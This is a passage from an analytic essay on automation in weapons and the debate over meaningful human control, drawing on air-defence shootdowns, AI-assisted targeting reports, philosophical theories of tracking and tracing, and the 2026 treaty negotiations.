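Patriot crews can use the system in two main ways. In semi-automatic mode they are "in the loop", so the system does not fire until they approve. In automatic mode they are "on the loop". Once they have made the launchers ready, the system can fire by itself unless they stop it, which they have only a few seconds to do. Bode and Watts say that American forces used automatic mode in Iraq because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly.

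The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer a transponder check and met all the criteria for a threat, so the crew launched. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its 2004 summary of the accident that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of who was flying where. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado based on its flight path. The crew trusted the computer's incorrect classification, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had ignored correct data.

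The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the ministry also criticised the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. It said the Patriot crew were fully trained, but more to recognise threats than to spot false alarms. These findings make their mistake easier to excuse than the one on the Vincennes, because the Patriot crew had no correct reading in front of them to overlook.

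A third such shootdown nearly occurred on 25 March, when a Patriot locked on to an American F-16. The pilot, whose instruments showed only that a radar was targeting him, destroyed the battery.

The two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate that the US Army called unacceptable. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. Bode and Watts describe a mainly procedural response. Patriot crews got slightly longer training and now needed permission from an air force controller before firing. This made mistakes less likely, but getting permission took so long that, according to the army psychologist John Hawley, it "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles.

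### How the operator's role shrank

Bode and Watts looked for a longer trend by cataloguing 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, with designs dating from the 1970s onwards. Eleven are short-range systems that protect ships and bases, another 11 defend wider areas, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system they recorded what it does automatically and how upgrades have changed it. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly it can respond in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once.

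They conclude that operators have gradually changed from controlling these systems to supervising them. Designers first automated detection and tracking, and later much of the work of ranking threats and choosing when to fire. Five of the short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to attacking it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten, and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. In an extreme form of the ironies of automation, the operator has very little to do most of the time, then has to understand several approaching objects and stop a mistaken attack within ten seconds, which may be impossible.

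The catalogue has limits. Bode and Watts had to rely on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and they deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners. A response time shows how fast a machine can act, but armies may not use it that way, and the rules that tell crews when to use automatic mode are mostly secret. The trend is still easy to believe, because faster missiles give armies a strong reason to automate.

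In a similar case in January 2020, an Iranian crew using a short-range Russian system, the Tor-M1, shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran was expecting an American attack, and the operator reportedly took the airliner for a cruise missile. He tried to ask his superiors for permission but could not get through, and he had about ten seconds to decide. Iranian leaders blamed human error, and a court later sent the crew's commander to prison.

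Bode and Watts' most original argument is that arrangements like these set the standard for human control when nobody objects to them. An army gives a task to a machine because people are too slow, and keeps an operator who can stop it. The system usually works, other armies buy it, and its makers and users describe it as under human control. When diplomats later discuss how much control a new weapon needs, the older systems serve as examples of enough control, and because a six-second veto is already normal, nobody has to argue that it is adequate.

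In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise every weapon release, even by Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, has written that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they operate within tight limits, aim at munitions rather than people and allow a human to override them.

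Those reasons are fairly good for a gun that fires at incoming shells. A brief veto may be enough when waiting would let a shell hit the ship and a mistake would usually only waste ammunition. The same veto is dangerous when it is the only protection for an aircraft with people in it, as in the Tornado case. I don't think the acceptance of Phalanx proves that governments will accept equally weak control over weapons that target people, but it gives them a precedent to cite.

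### Approving targets that a machine suggests

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to judge one suggestion from a machine, but people who use software that produces lists of targets may have to judge thousands. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the six intelligence officers it interviewed said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. Officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000 people.

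The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so their account of the human review is much less well established than the events on the Vincennes, which investigators could check against recorded data. Judging how much the reviewers contributed would require records of how long each review took and how often they rejected a target. A high approval rate would still be ambiguous, since it could mean that the suggestions were good or that nobody was checking them.

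Laboratory research gives some reason to expect that operators will check a machine's output poorly. People tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence, especially under time pressure, and neither expertise nor a warning that the computer may be wrong reliably prevents this. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), adds that the problem grows as machines improve, because operators have less reason to expect an error. He also describes the opposite mistake, trusting a machine too little, and cites the Vincennes as an example.

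### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who doesn't exist. This ideal soldier sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and then does what he decided. Human Rights Watch, for example, imagines a soldier who meets children playing with toy guns, and argues that he could recognise their mother's fear and hold his fire. Heller asks what would happen if the soldier had not slept for 36 hours and had just seen a friend die.

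He draws on decades of psychological research:

- In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants.
- Anxious police officers in another experiment made almost twice as many mistakes about whether to shoot as calm ones did. They shot at about one in five suspects who were surrendering.
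- Patriot operators who received conflicting information about an aircraft relied too heavily on whatever came first.
- Naval air-defence officers in a realistic simulation looked for evidence that confirmed their first guess, and experienced officers did so as much as trainees.

The last two results resemble what happened on the Vincennes, where a momentary code persuaded the crew that they were facing an F-14. More time does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. In August 2021 American forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, because the military had expected an attack from a car of that kind.

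Heller is persuasive about soldiers, but he compares them as they are today with the machines he expects. He writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than people do. He may be right, but judging real soldiers against an ideal machine is no fairer than judging real machines against an ideal soldier.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey would respond to human error by training and monitoring soldiers better and holding them more accountable. Heller answers that training people out of their biases mostly fails. Warning them about a bias does little, and asking them to suppress their emotions can make matters worse. Techniques that might help, such as considering the opposite of what one is about to do, take time that soldiers in combat don't have.

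This answers Sharkey's proposal about training well, but it answers the idea of giving people better equipment and procedures less well. Heller accepts that changing the setting of a choice can work, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food first, but he objects that armies cannot choose the settings in which they fight. Armies do choose what their screens display and who has to confirm a report before someone fires, even though they cannot choose what the enemy does.

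Each shootdown suggests changes of this kind, none of which requires soldiers with unusual powers of reasoning. After the Vincennes, Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and having a senior officer confirm any report that could change the decision to fire. Investigators wanted the transponder equipment to follow the selected aircraft automatically. According to Bode and Watts, the navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. In Iraq in 1994, someone could have told the F-15 pilots about the helicopters in one radio call.

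Better support for operators has limits. Some specialists still doubt that a well-trained crew could cope with all the data Aegis produces in a battle, and the Patriot's new rule shows that an extra check can take too much time. Better support makes the most sense when people have minutes to decide, as the F-15 pilots did. It can do little for someone with six seconds, and in that case the important human decision is whether to switch on automatic mode.

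### Certifying the target and the weapon

Cummings reaches a similar conclusion about where human judgement belongs. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and people in combat are rarely fully attentive to one thing. She therefore thinks that demanding a human at the controls gives false comfort, and that armies should concentrate on certifying two things before an attack:

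- **The target.** People with time to deliberate should decide that it is legitimate, and under what conditions a weapon may attack it.
- **The weapon.** Its makers and the army should prove, through rigorous testing, that it can identify and attack that kind of target better than people could in similar circumstances.

In Cummings's view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. It is more accurate than a pilot and does not get tired or frightened. In 2019 she wrote that image-recognition software was far too unreliable to identify moving targets, since it could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side, and battlefields are full of things in odd positions. She wanted humans to keep that job for the time being. But if a weapon ever proved better at it than people, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it.

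Passengers rely on taxi drivers in a similar way, trusting the licence more than their impression of the driver. The test also answers Heller's complaint about ideal soldiers, because it compares a particular machine with how real people perform. Cummings wants companies to share the risk, so she would remove the protection from liability that American arms manufacturers have for accidents on the battlefield.

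Cummings's own example shows how certifying the target can fail. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the coordinates its users had set. The people who chose the target were not under fire, and several reviews missed the mistake. Cummings replies that responsibility is at least clear in such cases. The CIA did dismiss one officer and reprimand six others, which is more than happened after the Vincennes, although these penalties came only after people had died.

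Certifying the weapon is harder still, because Cummings concedes that engineers do not know how to predict when learning software will misidentify something. Certification also depends on accurate figures. Officials claimed that in the 1991 Gulf War the Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation later put its success rate below 9%. Bode and Watts think the publicised success helped persuade the army to use automatic mode again in 2003. A certificate based on the official figures would have made leaving the Patriot switched on look much safer than it was.

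## The demand for meaningful human control over weapons

Cummings would let a weapon attack with nobody at the controls if people had certified both the weapon and its target beforehand. Many diplomats and campaigners instead demand meaningful human control, which means that humans must keep enough control over a weapon to be morally responsible for what it does. Few governments openly reject this aim, but governments disagree about how much control is enough and whether a treaty should require it.

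### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British organisation named after a treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and his colleagues argued that international law should require such control over each attack.

The idea spread quickly, partly because governments could agree that people should control autonomous weapons before they agreed on what those weapons were. Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. The American definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it, which arguably includes landmines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of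 war, uses a similar definition.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats by Heather Roff and Moyes, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that she should, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantial sense. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a suggested target is male would probably not have control in this sense.

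Roff and Moyes then list what human control requires:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** Users should know what the weapon will do within understood limits and be able to find out why it did something. If it breaks, it should fail gradually and not catastrophically.
- **Accurate information.** The user needs to understand the result she wants, how the weapon works and the surroundings in which it will operate.
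- **Timely action.** Someone has to start the weapon while the information is still current, and someone or something must be able to intervene in time. For very fast weapons, Roff and Moyes allow that another machine might do this.
- **Accountability.** People should know in advance that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

Roff and Moyes's strictest requirement is that a human must make a legal judgement about every attack. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts the duty to protect civilians on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that this judgement belongs at the tactical level, close to the fighting. In their view, approving a campaign does not give a general control over each attack in it, and a weapon may not begin another attack until a human orders it to.

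How often a weapon's user must judge whether an attack is lawful depends on what counts as one attack, which the law does not settle. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. If its user treats the whole flight as a single attack, she has to judge only once, although by the eighth hour an ambulance may have parked beside a radar. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to define an attack this broadly, so they think a promise to obey existing law is inadequate.

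They also insist that weapons are tools, not agents, so a commander cannot pass responsibility to them. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler can be at fault for neglecting to train a dolphin, which cannot itself commit a crime.

Roff and Moyes did not specify how predictable a weapon must be or how much information is enough. They regarded these as political decisions and took the word "meaningful" as a sign that governments still had to make them.

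### The American alternative

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, instead requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the American phrase is slightly older than Article 36's.

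A requirement for "judgment" is easier to meet than one for "control", because a person can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the US government said it meant human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it, and that the appropriate level would vary with the situation. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use, but exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack.

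For many weapons, requiring human judgement and requiring human control lead to the same result. An officer who understands a missile, chooses its target and launches it has exercised both. The two requirements differ when a weapon can go from one attack to another. Roff and Moyes would forbid this without a new human order, whereas an American official could approve it if he thought the original order involved enough judgement.

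On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Specialists disagree about how much to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants it to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the definition rather than rewrite it completely. The scope matters because a system like Lavender, which the Israeli officers said suggested targets for people to approve, is not an autonomous weapon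 under the present definition, however little those people contribute.

Other American policy has been moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April the military revised its guidance on choosing targets, which now describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges that these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the present, so this doesn't contradict the guidance, but it does go further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a human in the loop.

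The Pentagon has also tried to stop its suppliers from setting their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies to allow it "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command to build autonomous systems and supply them to the rest of the military.

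### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply a philosophical theory of control that engineers could use, which neither Article 36 nor the Pentagon had. They based it on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, which holds a person responsible for an act if it comes from the person's own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to machines. Some philosophers already argue that a person's tools can form part of her thinking. In the same way, a weapon, its screens and the people who design, program and launch it could together form the process that leads to an attack. Each half of guidance control then becomes a condition on this larger process:

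- **Tracking** replaces the requirement that a person's decision process respond to reasons. The whole system, machine included, must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing** replaces the requirement that the process be the person's own. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

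Tracking is modeled on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a tennis fan sees Roger Federer win match point on television and concludes that he is the new Wimbledon champion. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later that day he wins this year's match too. The fan's belief is true and she has good evidence, but she does not know that he has won, because she would believe it even if he had lost. Nozick concluded that a belief counts as knowledge only if it varies with the facts. The person would not hold it if it were false, and she would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances.

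A weapon has to be sensitive to facts in the same way. If there were children at the target, it would detect them, and if there were none, it would not report any. A good record does not prove that a weapon can do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was very good at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

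Tracking requires a weapon both to detect the relevant facts and to change its behaviour when those facts give people a reason to change it. A weapon that detected the children and attacked anyway would be like a man with severe agoraphobia who sees that someone in the street needs help but cannot make himself go out. He causes his own behaviour, but he lacks the rational control that would make him responsible for it.

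A system can track the reasons of its designers, or of the legislators who wrote the rules, rather than its operator's, and it can ignore an operator who wants to break those rules. How reliably it must respond to reasons depends on its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a care robot to detect signs of distress more reliably than a robot in a shop.

Tracing gets its name from cases like the drunk driver's, where responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. Van den Hoven had already applied the idea to pilots. In an emergency, pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system that reacts faster than they can. A pilot should therefore exercise responsibility before the flight, by checking that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do. The designers have a duty to make this check possible. Boeing failed in this duty when it left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual,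 so responsibility for what the pilots could not have known traces back to the company.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Everyone means well, but there is still a responsibility gap because no single person meets both parts of the condition.

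Commanders may find the condition hard to meet. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, wrote that before using an autonomous weapon, a general would need to consider its range and explosive power, whether it could operate lawfully in that place, how much supervision it needed, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could hack it and how well its operators were trained. Making her responsible by regulation does not ensure that she knows these things.

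### A robotaxi ride and a night of air defence

Suppose a woman takes a robotaxi home, and an officer who expects a missile attack during the night switches an air-defence battery to automatic mode. According to the theory, both machines can still be under meaningful human control even though nobody steers the car or approves the battery's shots.

| | Robotaxi | Battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
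| Reasons it should respond to | The passenger's destination, traffic law, the safety of people in the street | The order to protect the base, the laws of war, the safety of friendly and civilian aircraft |
| Facts it has to detect | Pedestrians, signals, stopped school buses | Whether an object is a missile or an aircraft, and where it is heading |
| How people can make this easier | Restricting it to certain streets, or giving it separate lanes | Keeping aircraft out of the area |
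| Who could satisfy tracing | Someone at the company who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it | The officer, if she understands the battery's errors and accepts responsibility for them |

The robotaxi can pass the tracking test without acting on the passenger's wish to go faster, because traffic law matters more. The Waymo in Santa Monica responded to the girl once she appeared. But if it did not respond to the queue of cars outside the school, it failed to track an earlier reason for caution, even if it braked faultlessly.

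The passenger does not have to meet the tracing condition, and usually could not, since she knows almost nothing about the software, but someone at the company must. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will make a named company answerable for how each car drives. This helps victims, but the theory requires an individual. If the engineers understood how the car behaves near schools but only the lawyers expected to answer for it, the company would have the same gap as the army with the overconfident commanders.

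The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado approved the launch, yet the battery was arguably not under meaningful human control. Its computer responded to features that the Tornado shared with a missile, much as the classifier responded to snow, and the crew's training had not prepared them well to notice this. A fully automatic battery in airspace that friendly aircraft had left might have been under better control, because anything falling towards it at great speed would almost certainly be a missile, and the officer who switched it on could know that.

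Direct human operation of a weapon is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree here with critics such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also reject the lawyer Mark Roorda's view that NATO's targeting procedures are already enough, because a commander can follow every procedure without understanding the weapon. In 2018 they agreed with the critics that robots could not tell a civilian from a fighter in a confused battle, so a robot that started attacks there without supervision would fail the tracking test.

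Their theory also differs from Watson's view that reliability is enough to justify letting machines operate. A very reliable weapon would still fail the theory's tracing condition if nobody understood it or if nobody accepted responsibility for it.

A weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be used wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. They count the weapon as under her control because it does what she wants, in line with her reasons, and they consider her guilty of a deliberate crime. Control in this sense makes it possible to blame the right person without protecting the people she attacks.

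### Five purposes and many meanings

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects that people demand meaningful human control without explaining what they want it for. She distinguishes five purposes, each of which puts the human in a different place:

- **Safety.** People should intervene wherever tests show that this reduces mistakes, and nowhere else.
- **Responsibility.** Someone has to answer for harm, but an owner who is liable by law could do this from a distance.
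- **Dignity.** If it is degrading for a machine to decide that a person should die, a human must make the final decision to kill.
- **Consent and democracy.** The people whom a system affects need to understand it well enough to challenge it.
- **Public confidence.** Sometimes the mere appearance of control is enough to keep people's trust in an institution.

The fifth purpose is close to what Watson calls an illusion. Davidovic's example is a self-driving car that keeps a human as a backup because pedestrians find it reassuring, even though this makes no measurable difference to safety. She claims only that anyone who keeps a human for this reason should design the system accordingly, not that the reason is a good one.

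The air-defence battery shows why her point is a good one. Automatic mode may be safer, because people are too slow to stop a missile. Dignity is not at stake when the target is a missile, but it matters a great deal when the target is a pilot. A treaty that required the same kind of control in both cases would be too strict for missiles or too lax for pilots.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they do state a purpose, which is to avoid unreasonable risks while making sure that some human remains responsible. Davidovic's objection applies better to diplomats, who have used the phrase without choosing a purpose. The diplomats can answer that the phrase's vagueness kept governments talking to one another. That defence was reasonable in 2013, but it becomes weaker as they approach an agreed text, because soldiers will have to apply that text.

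Scott Robbins, another philosopher, finds even more meanings in "meaningful human control" by examining each word. "Meaningful" can describe the human, who may need training or a licence, or it can describe the control. It can also refer to things that matter in life, such as judgements of what is good, which Robbins thinks people should not leave to machines. The human might be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the machine. They might control the system's training data, the information it receives, what it does or where it may be used.

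Robbins is especially good on the people machines affect. When he cycles through a city, he looks drivers in the eye to check that they have seen him, and changes course if they have not. He cannot do this with a driverless car, so he has lost some control over his own safety. Someone trying to surrender to an autonomous weapon would have the same problem, with much more at stake, but most proposals for human control concentrate on the soldiers using the weapon.

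He is less convincing about tracking. He points out that a machine could respond to human reasons without anyone being involved in a particular decision, and calls this a human style of control that a machine might exercise. That is true of tracking alone, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, which means that a human must understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

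### Whose reasons count

Herman Veluwenkamp found that the theory is ambiguous about which kind of reason a weapon should track. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against the act. The two can differ when people make mistakes. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a barracks, not knowing that it has become a hospital. Her motivating reason is her belief that it houses enemy soldiers, but the presence of patients is a normative reason not to attack. The weapon would fire if it tracked her motivating reason, but not if it tracked normative reasons.

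Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative reasons. Guidance control was meant to explain why an addict in the grip of a craving may not be responsible for what he does. He has motives and acts on them, but he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug.

This creates a second difficulty. According to later work on the theory, tracking helps to show who is responsible, because the people whose reasons a system responds to are the ones in control of it. But classical utilitarians think everyone has the same moral reason, to bring about as much happiness as possible. If they are right, the patients in the hospital give the operator, the programmer and the general the same reason to hold fire, and we could not tell from the weapon's response to that reason which of them was in control.

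Veluwenkamp identifies three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could deny that moral reasons are the same for everyone, which would commit them to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could accept tracking motives instead, but theories of responsibility like Fischer's would then no longer support their view. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible and use tracking only to determine whether the system behaves as it should. He prefers the last option, which gives up little because tracing already picks out a particular person.

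It would, however, change the verdict in the case of the commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon. Her weapon responds to her motives but not to the normative reasons against killing civilians, so it would no longer count as under meaningful human control. She would still be guilty, because the attack traces back to her. This seems an improvement, because most people who demand meaningful human control want to prevent such attacks and would be surprised that the original theory counts this one as meeting their demand.

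### Whether people inside these systems can keep control

In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the political theorist Elke Schwarz gives three reasons for doubting that people can have any meaningful control over weapons that rely on artificial intelligence. The post appeared on the ICRC's blog but does not represent the organisation's position.

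One reason Schwarz gives is that people who work with computers rely mostly on quick, automatic reasoning, and deliberate less the faster the machine is. Another is that a learning system can use only what someone has turned into data. A picture of a chair is fairly easy to label, but enmity and friendship are much harder, and even engineers may be unable to follow the resulting calculations. The last reason is that people lack the time to step in when a weapon like Phalanx responds within seconds.

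Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer the objections about speed and quick thinking well, because their theory does not rely on the operator's last few seconds. Designers have years to understand a weapon, and a commander may have hours to decide whether to switch it on. This answer does not work for learning systems, because if nobody can understand what a weapon will do, nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The theory already implies that such a weapon is not under meaningful human control, so Schwarz's argument is a reason not to use the weapon rather than a refutation of the theory.

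Schwarz's deeper worry is that technology changes the people who use it. Smartphones, for example, have changed what their owners pay attention to and what they expect of each other. She thinks that soldiers who work inside digital systems may likewise adopt the systems' logic of costs and efficiency. Moving decisions back to designers and commanders does not solve this, because they work with the same systems. Bode and Watts's account of how armies came to accept a veto window of a few seconds gives her some support.

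Still, the effect probably varies a great deal, depending on how many moral decisions the operators would otherwise make. Schwarz's argument is strongest for an analyst who approves hundreds of suggested human targets, and weaker for a crew whose gun fires at incoming shells, since that work involves few moral decisions.

### The negotiations in Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

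In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The standard in earlier drafts was human judgement and control appropriate to the context, which combines the American term with Article 36's. Such wording makes agreement easier but leaves each army to decide what its context requires.

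In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution to negotiate an instrument. The convention's five-day review conference in Geneva then ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, states instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention.

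António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" because the way to a treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, warned that the delay put civilians at risk and complained that states had excluded outside groups from many of the discussions. A procedural dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were following existing rules.

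More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. Anews wrote that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed immediate negotiations.

### The case for and against a binding treaty

Supporters of meaningful human control want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC proposes to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people and any that humans cannot meaningfully control. Both proposals would probably allow an autonomous gun that shoots down incoming shells.

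Their main argument is that the laws of war depend on human judgement. Someone has to distinguish civilians from fighters, decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and take precautions. A commander who does not know what a weapon will strike, where or when, cannot do this properly. The UN's human rights office adds that without a prohibition, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals.

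Opponents answer that existing law already covers these weapons. It forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and commanders remain bound by it. The United States has also argued in Geneva that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, in which case a ban might lead to more deaths. Heller's evidence about exhausted and frightened soldiers strengthens this argument, although it does not show that machines do better.

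Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing how it looks from outside. A state that kept to the treaty might then face an enemy that had secretly broken it.

The opponents are right that the law already applies, but as Roff and Moyes pointed out, it does not specify how large or how long an attack may be. A treaty could limit the area and duration over which a commander may leave a weapon to operate by itself, and the types of target it may attack. Soldiers would find such limits easier to follow than a general duty of meaningful control. Verification would remain difficult, but clear limits would give commanders a standard for training and discipline, and courts a standard for judging commanders afterwards.

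States that want a treaty can pursue one without consensus in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the Geneva talks, negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could well have a similar result, with most countries joining but many of those most likely to build the weapons staying out.

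## Does the comparison with transport hold for autonomous weapons?

Watson's argument covers weapons only if letting a machine kill is relevantly similar to letting it drive. Suppose an army launches an anti-tank drone that spends up to six hours searching a square of farmland ten kilometres across and attacks any tank it finds. It has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. Suppose also that a robotaxi collects a passenger in a city. Both machines classify what their sensors detect and act on the result without a human approving each step.

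Weapons that attack without human intervention may already exist. Miller (2025) cites a 2021 UN report according to which a Kargu-2 drone tracked and attacked fighters in Libya by itself. The report did not establish whether the drone killed anyone while operating autonomously.

### The parity argument

Aron Dombrovszki (2021) argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people who welcome driverless cars but want to ban autonomous weapons apply a double standard. He examines five objections to the weapons and argues that most also count against the cars, so anyone who relies on those objections should oppose both technologies or accept both. His claim is about weapons that nobody can stop after launch, and he says he is criticising the debate, not recommending the weapons.

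One objection is that armies will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. Dombrovszki replies that gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons also gave some armies a sudden advantage, so the objection would rule out nearly all new military technology. But this reply compares autonomous weapons with other military technology rather than with cars. Cheap robotaxis may lead people to take more taxis, but nobody expects them to make war more likely. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that anyone can tell whether a weapon causes wars, since we can't see what would have happened without it. He is more worried that autonomous weapons would suit small, covert attacks that escape public scrutiny.

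Another objection is that the weapons could malfunction, or that someone could hack or steal them. Dombrovszki points out that cars have the same weaknesses. He thinks the weapons may be safer, because they would operate only in militarised zones, where a fault would harm only combatants. This is too optimistic. The airliners that American and Iranian crews shot down in 1988 and 2020 were flying near military forces on alert, and armies often fight in cities. A company can also order its robotaxis off the road when it discovers a fault, but nobody can do this with the drone. Leveringhaus compares such weapons to landmines and asks how a navy would regain control of an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas after a war ended.

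Dombrovszki's best parallel is that cars and weapons both require difficult judgements. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge how much force was proportionate. Dombrovszki thinks city driving is just as hard. A driverless car has to understand a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules, and decide whether it may exceed the speed limit by 10%. Yet writers on cars expect machines to overcome human weaknesses, while writers on weapons expect them to fail. He admits that both expectations were speculative in 2021.

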